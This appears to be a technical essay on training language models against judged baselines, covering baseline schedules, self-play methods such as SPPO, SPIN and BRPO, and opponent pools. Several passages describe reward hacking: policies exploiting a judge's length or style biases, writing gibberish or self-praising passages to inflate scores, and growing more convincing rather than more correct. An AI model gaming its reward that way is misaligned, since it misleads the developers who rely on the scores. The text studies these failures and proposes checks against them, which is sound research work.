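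In a training run, that last case corresponds to two checkpoints about 0.41 apart in log-odds. Against an evenly matched baseline, they would win 50 and 60 percent of the time, and it would take about 300 prompts to tell them apart. Against a saturated baseline, the same checkpoints would win 95 and 96.6 percent of the time, and it would take about 1,900 prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a "mediocre" baseline is mediocre only relative to the models being compared, so a benchmark has to move to stronger baselines as the models improve. For a set of up to three models, they recommend dropping the external baseline and comparing every pair, which needs no more verdicts than comparing each model with a baseline. This suits a developer choosing between two or three checkpoints. It shows which checkpoint the judge prefers, though a checkpoint that exploits the judge will still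 win.

### A testing routine

The following routine tests a saved checkpoint at a plateau, or at fixed intervals during a long run. The sample sizes are judgements based on the calculations above.

1. Before training, set aside 500 prompts and collect answers to them from the source of the training baseline (A) and from two models of other families (B and C). Choose B and C to be about as strong as A, and compare each of them with A directly. Record the starting policy's win rate against all three.

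2. At each test, compare the checkpoint with A, B and C in both orders, using the training judge. This takes 3,000 verdicts. If the policy wins much more often on the training prompts than on the new ones against answers from A's source, it has probably memorised what wins on particular prompts. If the win rate on the new prompts is much lower against both B and C than the formula predicts, check the prompts on which the judge cannot separate them from A.

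3. Repeat the comparisons with a judge from another model family, and keep everything else the same. Report the length-controlled win rate beside the raw one. If the second judge is much less favourable, read the answers on which the two judges disagree.

4. Ask people to compare about 200 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, using B or C as the opponent. A win rate of 70 percent on 200 pairs is accurate to within about six points, enough to expose a large gap between people and the judge. The developer should also read several dozen of the policy's answers on their own, including some that won every comparison.

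5. To choose between checkpoints, compare them directly on the same prompts. Keep one baseline and one judge out of these decisions and use them only for the final result, because repeatedly choosing the checkpoint that scores best on a test makes that test too optimistic.

If the win rate falls with new baselines but holds with the second judge and human readers, the training baseline is the likely problem, and baseline answers from more varied sources should help. If the second judge or the human readers disagree with the training judge, the developer should repair the judge before changing the baseline, because the policy would still have an incentive to deceive the judge against a stronger baseline. If the win rate stays near 95 percent in every test, the policy is probably much better than all three baselines, and the developer needs stronger answers to measure further progress.

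## Replacing the baseline as the policy improves

A policy that beats every available baseline needs stronger baseline answers for both training and testing. Replacing the baseline makes the reward sensitive to further improvement again, but it also removes the limit that saturation puts on reward hacking. The developer has to choose when to replace the baseline, where to get the new answers, and whether to replace them for each prompt separately or for all prompts at once.

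### Dynamic Reference Scheduling

Lei and colleagues change the baseline one prompt at a time. Their method, Dynamic Reference Scheduling, gives every prompt its own ladder of stored answers:

1. The developers start from the five graded answers per prompt that they collected when selecting prompts, one from the starting policy and four from larger models.
2. Before training, they sort each prompt's answers from worst to best. The order varies, so GPT-4o may have written the second-lowest answer for one prompt and the best for another.
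3. Training starts with the lowest-ranked answer to each prompt as its baseline.
4. When a prompt comes up, the policy writes an answer and the judge compares it with the current baseline. If the policy wins, the next answer on the ladder becomes the baseline for that prompt's next turn. After a tie or a loss, the baseline stays.
5. A prompt never moves back down. Once it reaches the top answer, it keeps that baseline until training ends.

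The ladder includes the starting policy's own answer so that the policy wins often enough early in training.

Lei and colleagues compared this schedule with two alternatives on their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One mixed all the training data without a schedule. The other, a static schedule, split the data into two subsets by difficulty.

| Training | WritingBench | Creative writing | LongBench-Write | Average and spread |
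|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 83.71 | 70.24 | 92.56 | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| No schedule | 86.51 | 71.47 | 92.26 | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Static schedule | 86.40 | 72.84 | 92.26 | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
| Dynamic schedule | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

The spreads appear to be standard deviations over three evaluations of the same trained model. If so, the dynamic schedule's lead of 1.08 points over no schedule is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be evaluation noise. Its lead of 0.66 points over the static schedule is less than two standard errors, which is too small to rank the two with only three evaluations each. The evidence that the static schedule beats no schedule is even weaker. A second training run could also change the order.

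The comparison also omits the most relevant alternative, keeping one good baseline throughout. On WritingBench, the dynamic schedule scored 87.23 and the run with fixed Qwen-Plus answers as the baseline scored 86.98, a difference about the size of the evaluation spread. The fixed-baseline run used prompts from only one of the two training datasets. The experiment is therefore better evidence for ordering the training by difficulty than for replacing a well-chosen baseline.

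Preparing the data took 76 GPU hours and $609 in API fees, which would have been about $233 without Claude's answers. Each training run cost about another $54 in judge fees. The schedule adds no judge calls, because the judge still compares each answer with one baseline. A developer who already collects answers from several models to select prompts, as Lei and colleagues do, gets the ladder at no extra cost.

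### How a lucky win promotes a prompt too early

One win is weak evidence that the policy has overtaken a baseline answer. A policy that wins only 30 percent of its comparisons has an 83 percent chance of winning at least one of five (1 − 0.7⁵). Since prompts never move back, these early promotions accumulate.

Under the one-win rule, a longer run gives chance wins more opportunities to raise the baseline. Lei and colleagues trained for about 400 steps with 32 prompts per step, or 12,800 comparisons over 3,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about four times. A policy that never improved and had a constant 30 percent chance of winning would reach the top of a five-answer ladder on fewer than 1 percent of prompts after four turns, but on 89 percent after 20. Using the best available answers from the start left the policy worse than it was without training, so a long run with the one-win rule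 could end up with a baseline known to be harmful.

A safer rule requires a high win rate over several comparisons made at about the same time. The table compares how often two such rules would promote a prompt with the chance of at least one win in five turns, assuming independent comparisons.

| True win rate | At least 1 win in 5 | At least 6 wins in 8 | At least 11 wins in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
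| 10% | 41% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 83% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 14% | 11% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 55% | 66% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 96% | 99.7% |

GRPO often samples eight answers per prompt, and in that case a threshold of six wins in eight requires no additional answers or verdicts. The rule can also move a prompt back down to a weaker baseline when all eight answers lose. This happens in 43 percent of groups when the true win rate is 10 percent, and in 6 percent when it is 30 percent.

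With PPO and one answer per prompt, the same rule would need eight times as many answers and comparisons. For Writing-RL, judging would cost $430, the same as with eight baselines per prompt. A cheaper version checks only after a win. It samples seven more answers and promotes the prompt if at least five of them also win. A policy with a 30 percent win rate would then have about a 4 percent chance of promotion over five turns, compared with 83 percent if a single win were enough. If the policy won 40 percent of its 12,800 ordinary comparisons, the checks would add about 36,000 comparisons and $150. Generating the answers would be a larger burden than judging them, because the policy would have to write almost four times as many in total.

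A developer can also pool prompts from the same dataset that are at the same position on their ladders, and promote the whole group when the policy wins at least 70 of the group's latest 100 comparisons. This needs no verdicts beyond those from ordinary training, but it promotes easy and hard prompts together.

None of these rules corrects a bias that affects every verdict. If the judge favours the slot that holds the policy's answer, eight comparisons in that order will give too high a win rate. Before changing the baseline, the developer should also compare a few of the policy's current answers with the proposed replacement. At Writing-RL's rate of about $0.004 per comparison, testing eight answers costs about three cents per prompt, or about $100 for all 3,000 prompts. If every answer loses, the replacement is still too strong for that prompt.

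### Replacing every baseline at once

A developer can also replace all the baseline answers at once, usually with answers from a newer checkpoint of the policy. The newer checkpoint must first pass a gate, which is a test of whether it is good enough. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the gate in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind. A new version replaced the current best player, and generated the next training games, only if it won 55 percent of its games against that player.

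Each of these tests used 400 games. An equally strong challenger would pass by luck about 2 percent of the time, while one with a true win rate of 55 percent would pass about half the time. A similar test for judged answers, comparing two checkpoints on 400 prompts in both orders, takes 800 comparisons and costs about $3 at Writing-RL's rate. Writing a new set of 3,000 baseline answers takes much more computation than running this test.

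In AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues dropped the gate and always used the latest network. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Self-play can therefore succeed without a gate, but the programs differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the gate was harmful. In Go, the rules decide who wins, whereas a language model's answers are compared by a judge. If the model learns to mislead that judge, the judge will keep preferring the newer answers, so a gate for judged answers should use a different judge from the one used in training.

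The gate should also compare the candidate directly with the baseline it would replace. The training system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) first used training loss to decide when a larger network could replace the active player. The larger network had a lower loss because it had received extra training on the same data, and the system promoted a candidate about 270 Elo points weaker than the active player, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 17 percent on average. The revised gate requires a score of at least 48 percent in two consecutive matches. For a language model, a rising training reward is a similarly indirect measure, so a direct comparison on new prompts is safer.

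Some developers instead replace the opponent on a fixed schedule. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model learns a game against a frozen copy of itself, and the newest copy replaces that opponent every 75 updates. The model's average payoff against a separate test opponent rose to 0.35 at step 100 and fell to −0.95 at step 125. Each test used only 20 matches per role, and a later result of −0.5 for one role had a 95 percent interval from −3.8 to 2.9. The fall may therefore be noise, but the results don't show steady improvement with each replacement.

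*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) uses a similar schedule for language-model agents that call tools. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the frozen baseline for all tasks. The system saves the baseline's attempts and reuses them throughout the round, then discards them along with the tasks. Reusing attempts takes less compute than sampling new baseline answers for every update.

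Evidence that a newer opponent improves the policy is mixed even in games. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained players of a card game against either a fixed strategy or earlier versions of themselves. With PPO, training against earlier versions worked better, winning 88.7 percent of games in one test, compared with 83.9 percent after training against the fixed strategy. With a different learning algorithm, training against the fixed strategy worked better, at 77.9 percent compared with 75.4 percent. For each algorithm, the same training method came out ahead in the other two tests.

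### Moving the baseline gradually

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) updates the baseline slightly at every step. Its algorithm, J-BOND, uses a second copy of the model, called the anchor, as the baseline. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two. If a reward model scores the policy's answer below both anchor answers, the policy receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8. Otherwise, it receives 0. The policy also learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers.

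After each update, the anchor's weights θ move 2 percent of the way towards the policy's:

θ(anchor) ← 0.98 × θ(anchor) + 0.02 × θ(policy)

The anchor is a moving average of the policy that lags about 50 steps behind it. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, Sessa and colleagues compared this moving average with copying the whole policy into the anchor every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both methods, but the policy trained with the moving average drifted much less from the starting model.

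The anchor is also J-BOND's KL reference model, so this experiment changed both the baseline and the KL reference model, which a developer can change separately. Changing the KL reference model has a large effect by itself. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that with a reward of 0 or 1, each round of exact optimisation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If each round's result becomes the next round's KL reference model, these factors multiply, and the penalty no longer limits the total drift.

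An earlier experiment by Sessa and colleagues shows how replacing the anchor prevents saturation. They trained a summarisation model to imitate the best of N answers from an anchor. The reward soon levelled off when they kept the anchor fixed, sooner for smaller N, but it kept rising when they replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps. The scores came from the reward model used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the summaries themselves kept improving.

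Replacing the baseline repeatedly can go too far because the effects of each round multiply. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round makes the policy only as good as the best of N answers from the starting model. A second round starts from that better policy. Ten perfect rounds with N = 2 would therefore equal choosing the answer the reward model scores highest among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, answers from the starting model. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually leads to over-optimisation of the reward. Many small replacements can therefore make a policy exploit the reward model's errors as much as one very demanding baseline would.

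The anchor's update speed is hard to choose in advance. Faster updates made the reward rise faster on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but Sessa and colleagues note that updating too slowly limits optimisation and updating too quickly makes training unstable. A moving-average anchor also changes at every step, so its answers can't be stored and reused. J-BOND has to keep a second model in memory and generate two extra answers per prompt.

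### Adding the policy's own answers to the ladder

*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a list of stored answers, ordered from worst to best, that grows during training. Each prompt's list starts with four answers. The judge places every new answer between two stored ones, or above or below them all, and then ranks any new answers that share a position. The reward runs from −1 for the lowest-ranked answer in the group to +1 for the highest.

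After each ranking, a few rules update the ladder. If any new answers beat the top stored answer, the best of them becomes the new top, at most once per pass through the data. If at least three new answers land in the same gap between stored answers, one from the middle joins the ladder there. Stored answers other than the top and bottom ones drop out after several passes with no new answers next to them. Over four passes, the average ladder grew from 4 to about 7.5 answers, and by the end the policy had written most of the highest-placed ones.

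The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared ladders that were updated throughout training with ladders that were frozen after the first pass. Some ladders began with answers from Nectar, an existing dataset of ranked answers, and others began with the policy's own answers.

| Source of the first answers | Frozen after the first pass | Updated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 55.01 | 57.27 |
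| The policy | 56.54 | 55.34 |

The scores are averages over four benchmarks. Updating the ladder helped when it began with outside answers and hurt when it began with the policy's own. It also increased the tokens the judge processed, by 31 and 26 percent respectively. The difference in scores may arise because the policy's own answers already covered the range where its later answers fell, so new ones added little.

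These results are weak evidence for either choice. *RankBuffer* gives no error bars for them, and the same Qwen model was the judge in training and in all four benchmarks, so higher scores could reflect better exploitation of that judge. The reward doesn't saturate even when every answer beats the whole frozen ladder, because the judge still ranks the answers against one another. Updating could matter more for a plain win-rate reward, which lacks this ranking step.

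### Side effects and remedies

Suppose the policy and the new baseline each beat the old baseline 90 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's win rate will fall from 90 to 50 percent when the baseline changes, although its answers are no worse. Automatic rules that stop a run or restore an old checkpoint after a fall in reward need to allow for this. Replacing the baseline answers for different prompts at different times, as Dynamic Reference Scheduling does, spreads out the fall. If each prompt has eight stored baseline answers and the reward is the share of them that the policy's answer beats, replacing one stored answer at a time lowers the reward for any given policy answer by at most 0.125 per replacement.

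In PPO, replacing the baseline also causes a problem for the critic, whose predictions are still based on the old reward. If it predicts 0.9 when the true average is now 0.5, a win gets an advantage of +0.1 and a loss gets −0.9, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. For a while, training mostly discourages losing answers and hardly reinforces winning ones. The developer can pause policy updates until the critic's predictions match the new rewards, or include the baseline answer in the critic's input. A higher learning rate for the critic also helps. Lei and colleagues set the critic's rate at ten times the policy's, although they don't present this as a remedy for baseline changes.

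If the baseline changes constantly, the critic cannot adapt quickly enough. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) avoids a constantly moving objective by choosing an opponent from a pool of earlier checkpoints for each episode and keeping it fixed throughout that episode. For PPO with stored answers, a few well-spaced replacements are probably easier to handle than many small ones. GRPO has no critic, but it must still compare all the answers in a group with the same baseline.

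After several replacements, the training curve no longer measures progress, because the win rate can stay at 50 percent whether or not the policy improves. Recording each prompt's position on its ladder helps, but promotions can come from lucky wins. Another option is to compare each new baseline with the previous one and add up the gains in log-odds, although the errors also accumulate. With 500 comparisons per pair of baselines and win rates near 75 percent, the total after ten replacements is uncertain by about ±0.64 in log-odds. A held-out baseline kept fixed for the whole run gives a more direct measure of progress.

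A long enough run will beat every answer on the ladder, and the reward will saturate again. This was very unlikely in Writing-RL, with four turns per prompt. When it happens, the developer can add answers from a stronger model or stop training. If no stronger model is available, the best of several policy answers can become the next baseline, if people or a separate judge confirm that it is better than the current one. A wider variety of opponents may also help. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), simulated badminton players learned by self-play, and training them against a broader range of earlier opponents delayed apparent saturation.

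Baselines written by the policy can preserve its faults. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a style adds two points to an answer's score without improving it. If the policy leads an old baseline by three points even without the style, dropping the style lowers the win probability by only 0.04. If the policy's current answers, which use the style, become the new baseline, dropping it lowers the win probability from 0.50 to 0.12, which makes the fault much harder to unlearn.

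Before using the policy's answers as baselines, the developer should have a second judge and a few people compare them with the old baselines. If they find a fault that the policy has learned, the new baselines should come from an earlier checkpoint without it. Keeping some answers from other models in the training set also helps, as long as they are strong enough that the policy still loses to them when it relies on the fault.

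## Comparing the policy with its own answers and earlier versions

A developer can avoid choosing and replacing baselines by using the current policy's own answers as baselines. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the judge compares those answers with one another. The baseline improves whenever the policy does, so the policy never wins every comparison. However, the win rate no longer measures progress.

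### Why the average stays near one half

Let y and y′ be two answers that the policy writes independently to the same prompt. If ties count as half a win, then

P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1

When a policy is compared with itself, both answers come from the same distribution, so its average win rate is ½ on every prompt, for every policy. A policy that improves for 400 steps and one that gets worse will both have a win rate of about 50 percent. The win rate is also close to 50 percent against a recent earlier version, as in SPIRAL, so the developer needs a held-out baseline to measure progress.

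Training relies on differences between the answers. An average of one half helps, because p(1 − p) is largest there, but the signal can still fade if the policy's answers become too similar. Suppose the scores of its answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two answers then typically differ by about 0.7, and the better one wins 67 percent of the time. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the better one wins only about 54 percent.

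*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for judges that score one answer at a time. As the policy improved, the scores within a group bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In one group, scores for the same answer varied about as much when it was rescored as scores varied between different answers. Comparing answers directly may delay the problem, but no judge can reliably rank equally good answers.

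### A random answer from the group

Jia and colleagues used the policy's own answers as baselines to train the writing model Writing-Zero. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), handles each prompt as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. BRPO picks one of them at random as the baseline for the whole group.
3. The judge compares each answer with the baseline, writes a critique and gives both a score from 0 to 10.
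4. An answer that outscores the baseline gets +1, and every other answer gets −1. If the judge votes more than once, an answer must win every vote to get +1.
5. BRPO uses these values directly as advantages. It doesn't subtract the group mean or divide by the standard deviation.
6. BRPO drops the prompt if the sum of the advantages, ignoring its sign, is more than 0.6 times the group size.

With 16 answers, the last step drops groups with 13 or more wins, or with 3 or fewer. It keeps a group with 12 wins and 4 losses because wins minus losses is 8, or 0.5 times the group size. It drops a group with 13 wins and 3 losses because the difference is 10, or 0.625 times the group size.

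Jia and colleagues want this filter to remove unusually strong or weak baselines, but if the judge is consistent, BRPO would drop 44 percent of groups. A baseline picked at random is equally likely to hold any rank, so the number of answers that beat it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15, and seven of these 16 outcomes fall outside the limits. If the judge flipped a coin for every verdict, about half the answers would usually beat the baseline, and BRPO would drop only about 2 percent of groups. A very low drop rate may therefore mean that the judge can't tell the answers apart.

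### Do the advantages average zero?

BRPO skips normalisation because, according to Jia and colleagues, its advantages have an expected value of zero. This is nearly true with one vote, no position bias and no ties between different answers. The baseline is then as likely to beat another answer as to lose to it, so the other 15 answers average zero. The baseline should tie with itself, which counts as −1 and brings the group's average to −1/16. With a perfectly consistent judge, the filter cancels this shift because the groups it keeps have between 4 and 12 wins, averaging 8 out of 16.

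Ties and split votes cause a larger shift. If a share q of comparisons ends in a tie or a split vote, an answer wins with probability (1 − q)/2 and gets −1 the rest of the time:

average advantage = (1 − q)/2 − (1 + q)/2 = −q

Suppose two answers are equally good and the judge votes twice, with each vote a coin flip. The two votes disagree in half of these comparisons, so the average advantage is −0.5. With one vote, exact ties should be rare because the judge gives decimal scores. The claim is therefore a fair approximation for a single vote but not for repeated voting.

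In theory, subtracting the same constant from every advantage adds noise without changing the expected update. The policy trained with two votes per comparison in fact scored slightly higher on Jia and colleagues' test set than the one trained with a single vote, 3.86 against 3.84.

Even when advantages average zero over many groups, they can also be unbalanced within each group. Against a weak baseline, 12 of 16 answers may get +1, and the update makes all 12 more likely, including four from the lower half of the group. Subtracting the group mean would correct this. Giving ties and split votes an advantage of 0 would remove the negative shift. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent verdicts should earn 0 or −1.

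### What Writing-Zero shows

Jia and colleagues trained two models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and an in-house model already fine-tuned to reason and follow instructions. They trained each model once with BRPO and once with GRPO and a scalar reward model. WritingBench scores here are out of 10.

| Model and training | Jia and colleagues' test set | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.23 | 6.89 |
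| Base model, scalar reward | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model, BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model, scalar reward | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model, BRPO | 3.93 | 8.68 |

BRPO did better on the test set and worse on WritingBench. The test-set scores come from a reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences for answers to the same 211 prompts. They report that it agrees well with human judgement. The policy trained from the base model with the scalar reward scored 8.87 on WritingBench, which they attribute to reward hacking because the policy had started to write gibberish. That explains the reversal for the base model. However, the fine-tuned model shows a smaller reversal, and they don't mark its score as inflated.

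The answers themselves give clearer evidence of hacking. With the scalar reward, the policy trained from the base model added long passages explaining how well its text met the request. These passages had an average length of 417, compared with 58 under BRPO. Whole answers averaged 1,872 with the scalar reward and 1,292 under BRPO.

People also compared the two trained versions of the fine-tuned model on 166 prompts. They rated the BRPO version better on 28, the same on 120 and worse on 18. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur about 18 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence for BRPO over the scalar reward. The comparison with the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning was much clearer, with 47 better, 106 the same and 13 worse.

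None of these results isolates the choice of baseline, because the scalar and BRPO arms used different judges as well as different algorithms. The scalar model was the more accurate judge on two internal sets of writing comparisons, at 64.7 and 62.8 percent against 57.5 and 54.8 percent for BRPO's judge. BRPO's better test-set score therefore did not come from a judge that ranks ordinary answers more accurately, but it could have come from one that is harder to exploit, which these accuracies don't measure.

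Jia and colleagues first considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the next baseline. They say the policy soon overtook the old answer, which then became too weak to learn from. They also argue that choosing the best answer would require an extra model to score single answers, since their judge only compares pairs. They give no numbers for the idea and did not test a fixed baseline.

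The second objection is not decisive, because a developer can rank a group with pairwise comparisons alone. The strength of the first depends on how quickly the policy improves between visits to the same prompt. *RRC* reports good results with eight frozen answers, so an opponent that improves along with the policy may not always be the better choice.

### Ranking the whole group

With one random baseline, the judge sorts the group's answers by whether they beat it. Two answers on the same side get the same reward, even if one is much better. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Rewarding Creativity* to train a 72-billion-parameter storytelling model, giving +1 to answers the judge preferred to the baseline and −1 to worse ones. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 72.4 percent of comparisons. They preferred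 the earlier model's stories in 17.5 percent, and the rest were ties.

Li and colleagues also replaced their judge with a scalar reward model and kept the rest of the training method the same. Readers preferred the policy trained with the original judge, with a win rate of 62.7 percent. That judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 54.1 percent for the scalar model. Much of the gain probably came from the better judge, so the result is weak evidence about random baselines, which they did not test separately.

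*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave every answer its own random opponent from the group. A win earns +2 and a loss −2, and GRPO then normalises the rewards together with penalties for length and structure. With separate opponents, luck can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose a perfect judge compares eight answers. The fourth-best loses if its opponent is one of the three better answers, and the fifth-best wins if its opponent is one of the three worse answers. Both happen in 18 percent of groups, and the worse answer then gets the higher reward. With a perfect judge, a shared baseline never reverses two answers, but it often fails to separate them.

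Comparing all pairs avoids both problems but takes more judge calls. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model write four answers to each prompt and judge all six pairs itself. It judged each pair twice in each order, which takes 24 calls per prompt. An answer's reward is the number of verdicts it wins divided by 24. This adapts the Copeland method from voting theory, which ranks candidates by how many of their head-to-head contests they win. The method gives a ranking even when the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

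Ou and colleagues counted a win only if the two answers differed in length by less than about 20 percent, and gave shorter winners slightly more credit. After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 52.37 to 59.90 percent. It reached only 54.01 percent when each pair was judged in one order, so judging in both orders to cancel position bias accounted for much of the improvement. They did not test training against stored baseline answers.

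A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. The winner of each match advances, and an answer's reward depends on how far it gets. But with eight answers, a random draw and a perfect judge, the best two have a 43 percent chance of meeting before the final, which leaves the second-best answer ranked too low. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding the draw. They generate one of the eight answers by always choosing the most likely next token, then compare the other seven with it. The resulting scores set the seeds, and the strongest seed meets the weakest in the first round. Answers that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores from earlier matches.

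Zhang and colleagues report that this seeded tournament estimated advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs, and that their method clearly outperformed standard training on travel planning, research reports and writing. They measured accuracy against the all-pairs ranking, so a close match shows that the tournament reproduces the judge's preferences with fewer comparisons, but not that those preferences are right.

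| Method | Comparisons, 8 answers | Comparisons, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One random baseline | 7 | 15 |
| Separate random opponents | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 |
| Single elimination, random draw | 7 | 15 |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 30 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers, so the seeded tournament needs 28 calls for eight answers. With a single order and Writing-RL's rate of about $0.004 per call, 400 steps of 32 prompts each would cost roughly $380 with one random baseline and $1,500 with all pairs. For groups of four, comparing all pairs takes only six comparisons, so a tournament saves little. The seeded version is more worthwhile with 16 answers or when comparisons are expensive, such as those between agents' long action records.

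### Playing against the previous version

In self-play against an earlier version, the opponent stays fixed for a whole round of training, so the policy's win rate can rise above 50 percent until the opponent is replaced.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a game between two policies whose win rates add up to 1. They look for the policy π that does best against its most difficult opponent π′:

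max over π, min over π′: average of P(y beats y′)

Here y comes from π and y′ from π′. A policy that solves this problem wins at least half the time against any opponent, according to the judge. Their method, SPPO, approaches the solution in rounds. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge estimates how likely each answer is to beat another answer from that policy. The next policy then learns to satisfy

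log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) = η × (P(y beats π_old) − ½)

where η sets the size of the change. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. With η = 5, an answer that wins 70 percent of the time should become e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. An answer that wins 50 percent keeps its probability, and one that wins 30 percent becomes 2.7 times less likely. The ½ is the average win rate of the old policy against itself, so only answers that do better than this average become more likely.

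Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 60,000 prompts, with a judge of only 0.4 billion parameters. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 11 points to 28.53 percent. AlpacaEval uses a different judge, so the gain was not limited to the judge used in training. SPPO also kept its gains on other benchmarks, while repeated rounds of DPO tended to lose them. These experiments show that an earlier version of the policy can be a useful opponent, but they don't compare it with a well-chosen fixed baseline.

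The size of SPPO's updates depends on the judge's probabilities, so an overconfident judge causes changes that are too large. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO for not calibrating the distance between the win probability and ½, and adjusts that distance for how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are. SPPO also measures change from the previous policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, therefore describes SPPO as a form of Nash learning in which the policy is its own KL reference. The total drift can keep growing, as it can with any KL reference that changes every round.

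SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), also trains against the previous version but needs no judge. For each prompt, it pairs a human answer with an answer from the previous version and always treats the human answer as the winner. Training raises the probability of the human answer relative to the previous version's answer. In the paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the second round of SPIN outperformed DPO trained on 62,000 new preference examples on most test datasets.

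SPIN's opponent keeps changing, but its human answers stay fixed, which limits what the policy can learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACE* that if the model's answer matches the human one, the difference that SPIN tries to increase is zero whatever the model does, so the training signal disappears. In their experiments, SPIN's average benchmark score peaked in the second round and then fell. Their own method trains the model to recognise each answer separately as human or generated, and its scores were more stable.

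### Keeping a pool of past opponents

If the judge's preferences are circular, a policy trained only against its latest version can keep cycling without improving. It may also lose the ability to beat opponents it no longer trains against. Game-playing systems reduce both risks by keeping a pool of earlier versions. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, chose opponents from such a pool based on how often the current player beat them.

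If x is the current player's win rate against an opponent, AlphaStar gave that opponent a weight f(x). Its chance of being chosen was its weight divided by the sum of all weights. One formula favours hard opponents and the other favours evenly matched ones:

f(x) = (1 − x)^k for hard opponents
f(x) = x(1 − x) for evenly matched opponents

A larger k gives the hardest opponents a larger share of the games. The table shows both formulas applied to a pool of four earlier versions, with k = 2.

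| Current win rate against this version | Chance of selection, hard | Chance of selection, evenly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 70% | 9% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 20% | 65% | 24% |

The second formula is the same p(1 − p) that describes saturation, so it selects the opponents whose results vary most. It seems safer for judged answers, because the first formula assigns most comparisons to opponents so strong that many recorded wins may be judging errors.

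For language models, the pool can store a few answers per prompt from each checkpoint instead of whole models. With 3,000 prompts and ten checkpoints, saving one answer per prompt from each checkpoint makes 30,000 texts. The pool can also show that the policy has become worse by the judge's standard, which comparisons within a group can't. For example, an old version might start winning 80 percent of its comparisons with the current policy.

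The evidence that pools of earlier versions help comes mainly from games. Wang, Chen and colleagues mention a variant of SPIN that draws its generated answers from a mixture of earlier versions to make training more stable. SPIN is closer than games are to language-model training with judged answers, but it has no judge, so the variant doesn't show how much a pool would help with a win-rate reward.

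### When the judge is wrong

Changing the opponent doesn't correct the judge's biases. If the judge overrates long answers, the longer of two current answers still has an advantage, however long both are. Against a fixed baseline, that advantage would shrink once the policy won nearly every comparison. Ou and colleagues saw the effect of length bias when they removed their length rule. The model's summaries rose to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few rounds, while they stayed near 600 with the rule.

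Training the judge alongside the policy may not help either. In SERL, the model earns a reward as a judge when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking from its own verdicts. Removing this reward lowered the AlpacaEval result from 59.90 to 54.50 percent, so the reward did help the policy on that test. But it measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, so a judge that always chose the answer with more headings would still earn it.

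The self-trained models in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* show how far a policy can exploit a faulty judge. Each model wrote four answers to each maths problem and then judged each one separately, without seeing the solution. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The judge never compared two answers, so this is not a win-rate reward. In the paper, "anchored" describes a judge whose verdict depends too much on the answer it has just read, not a comparison with a baseline answer. The "hidden anchor" is the known solution, which the experiment used to check the judge.

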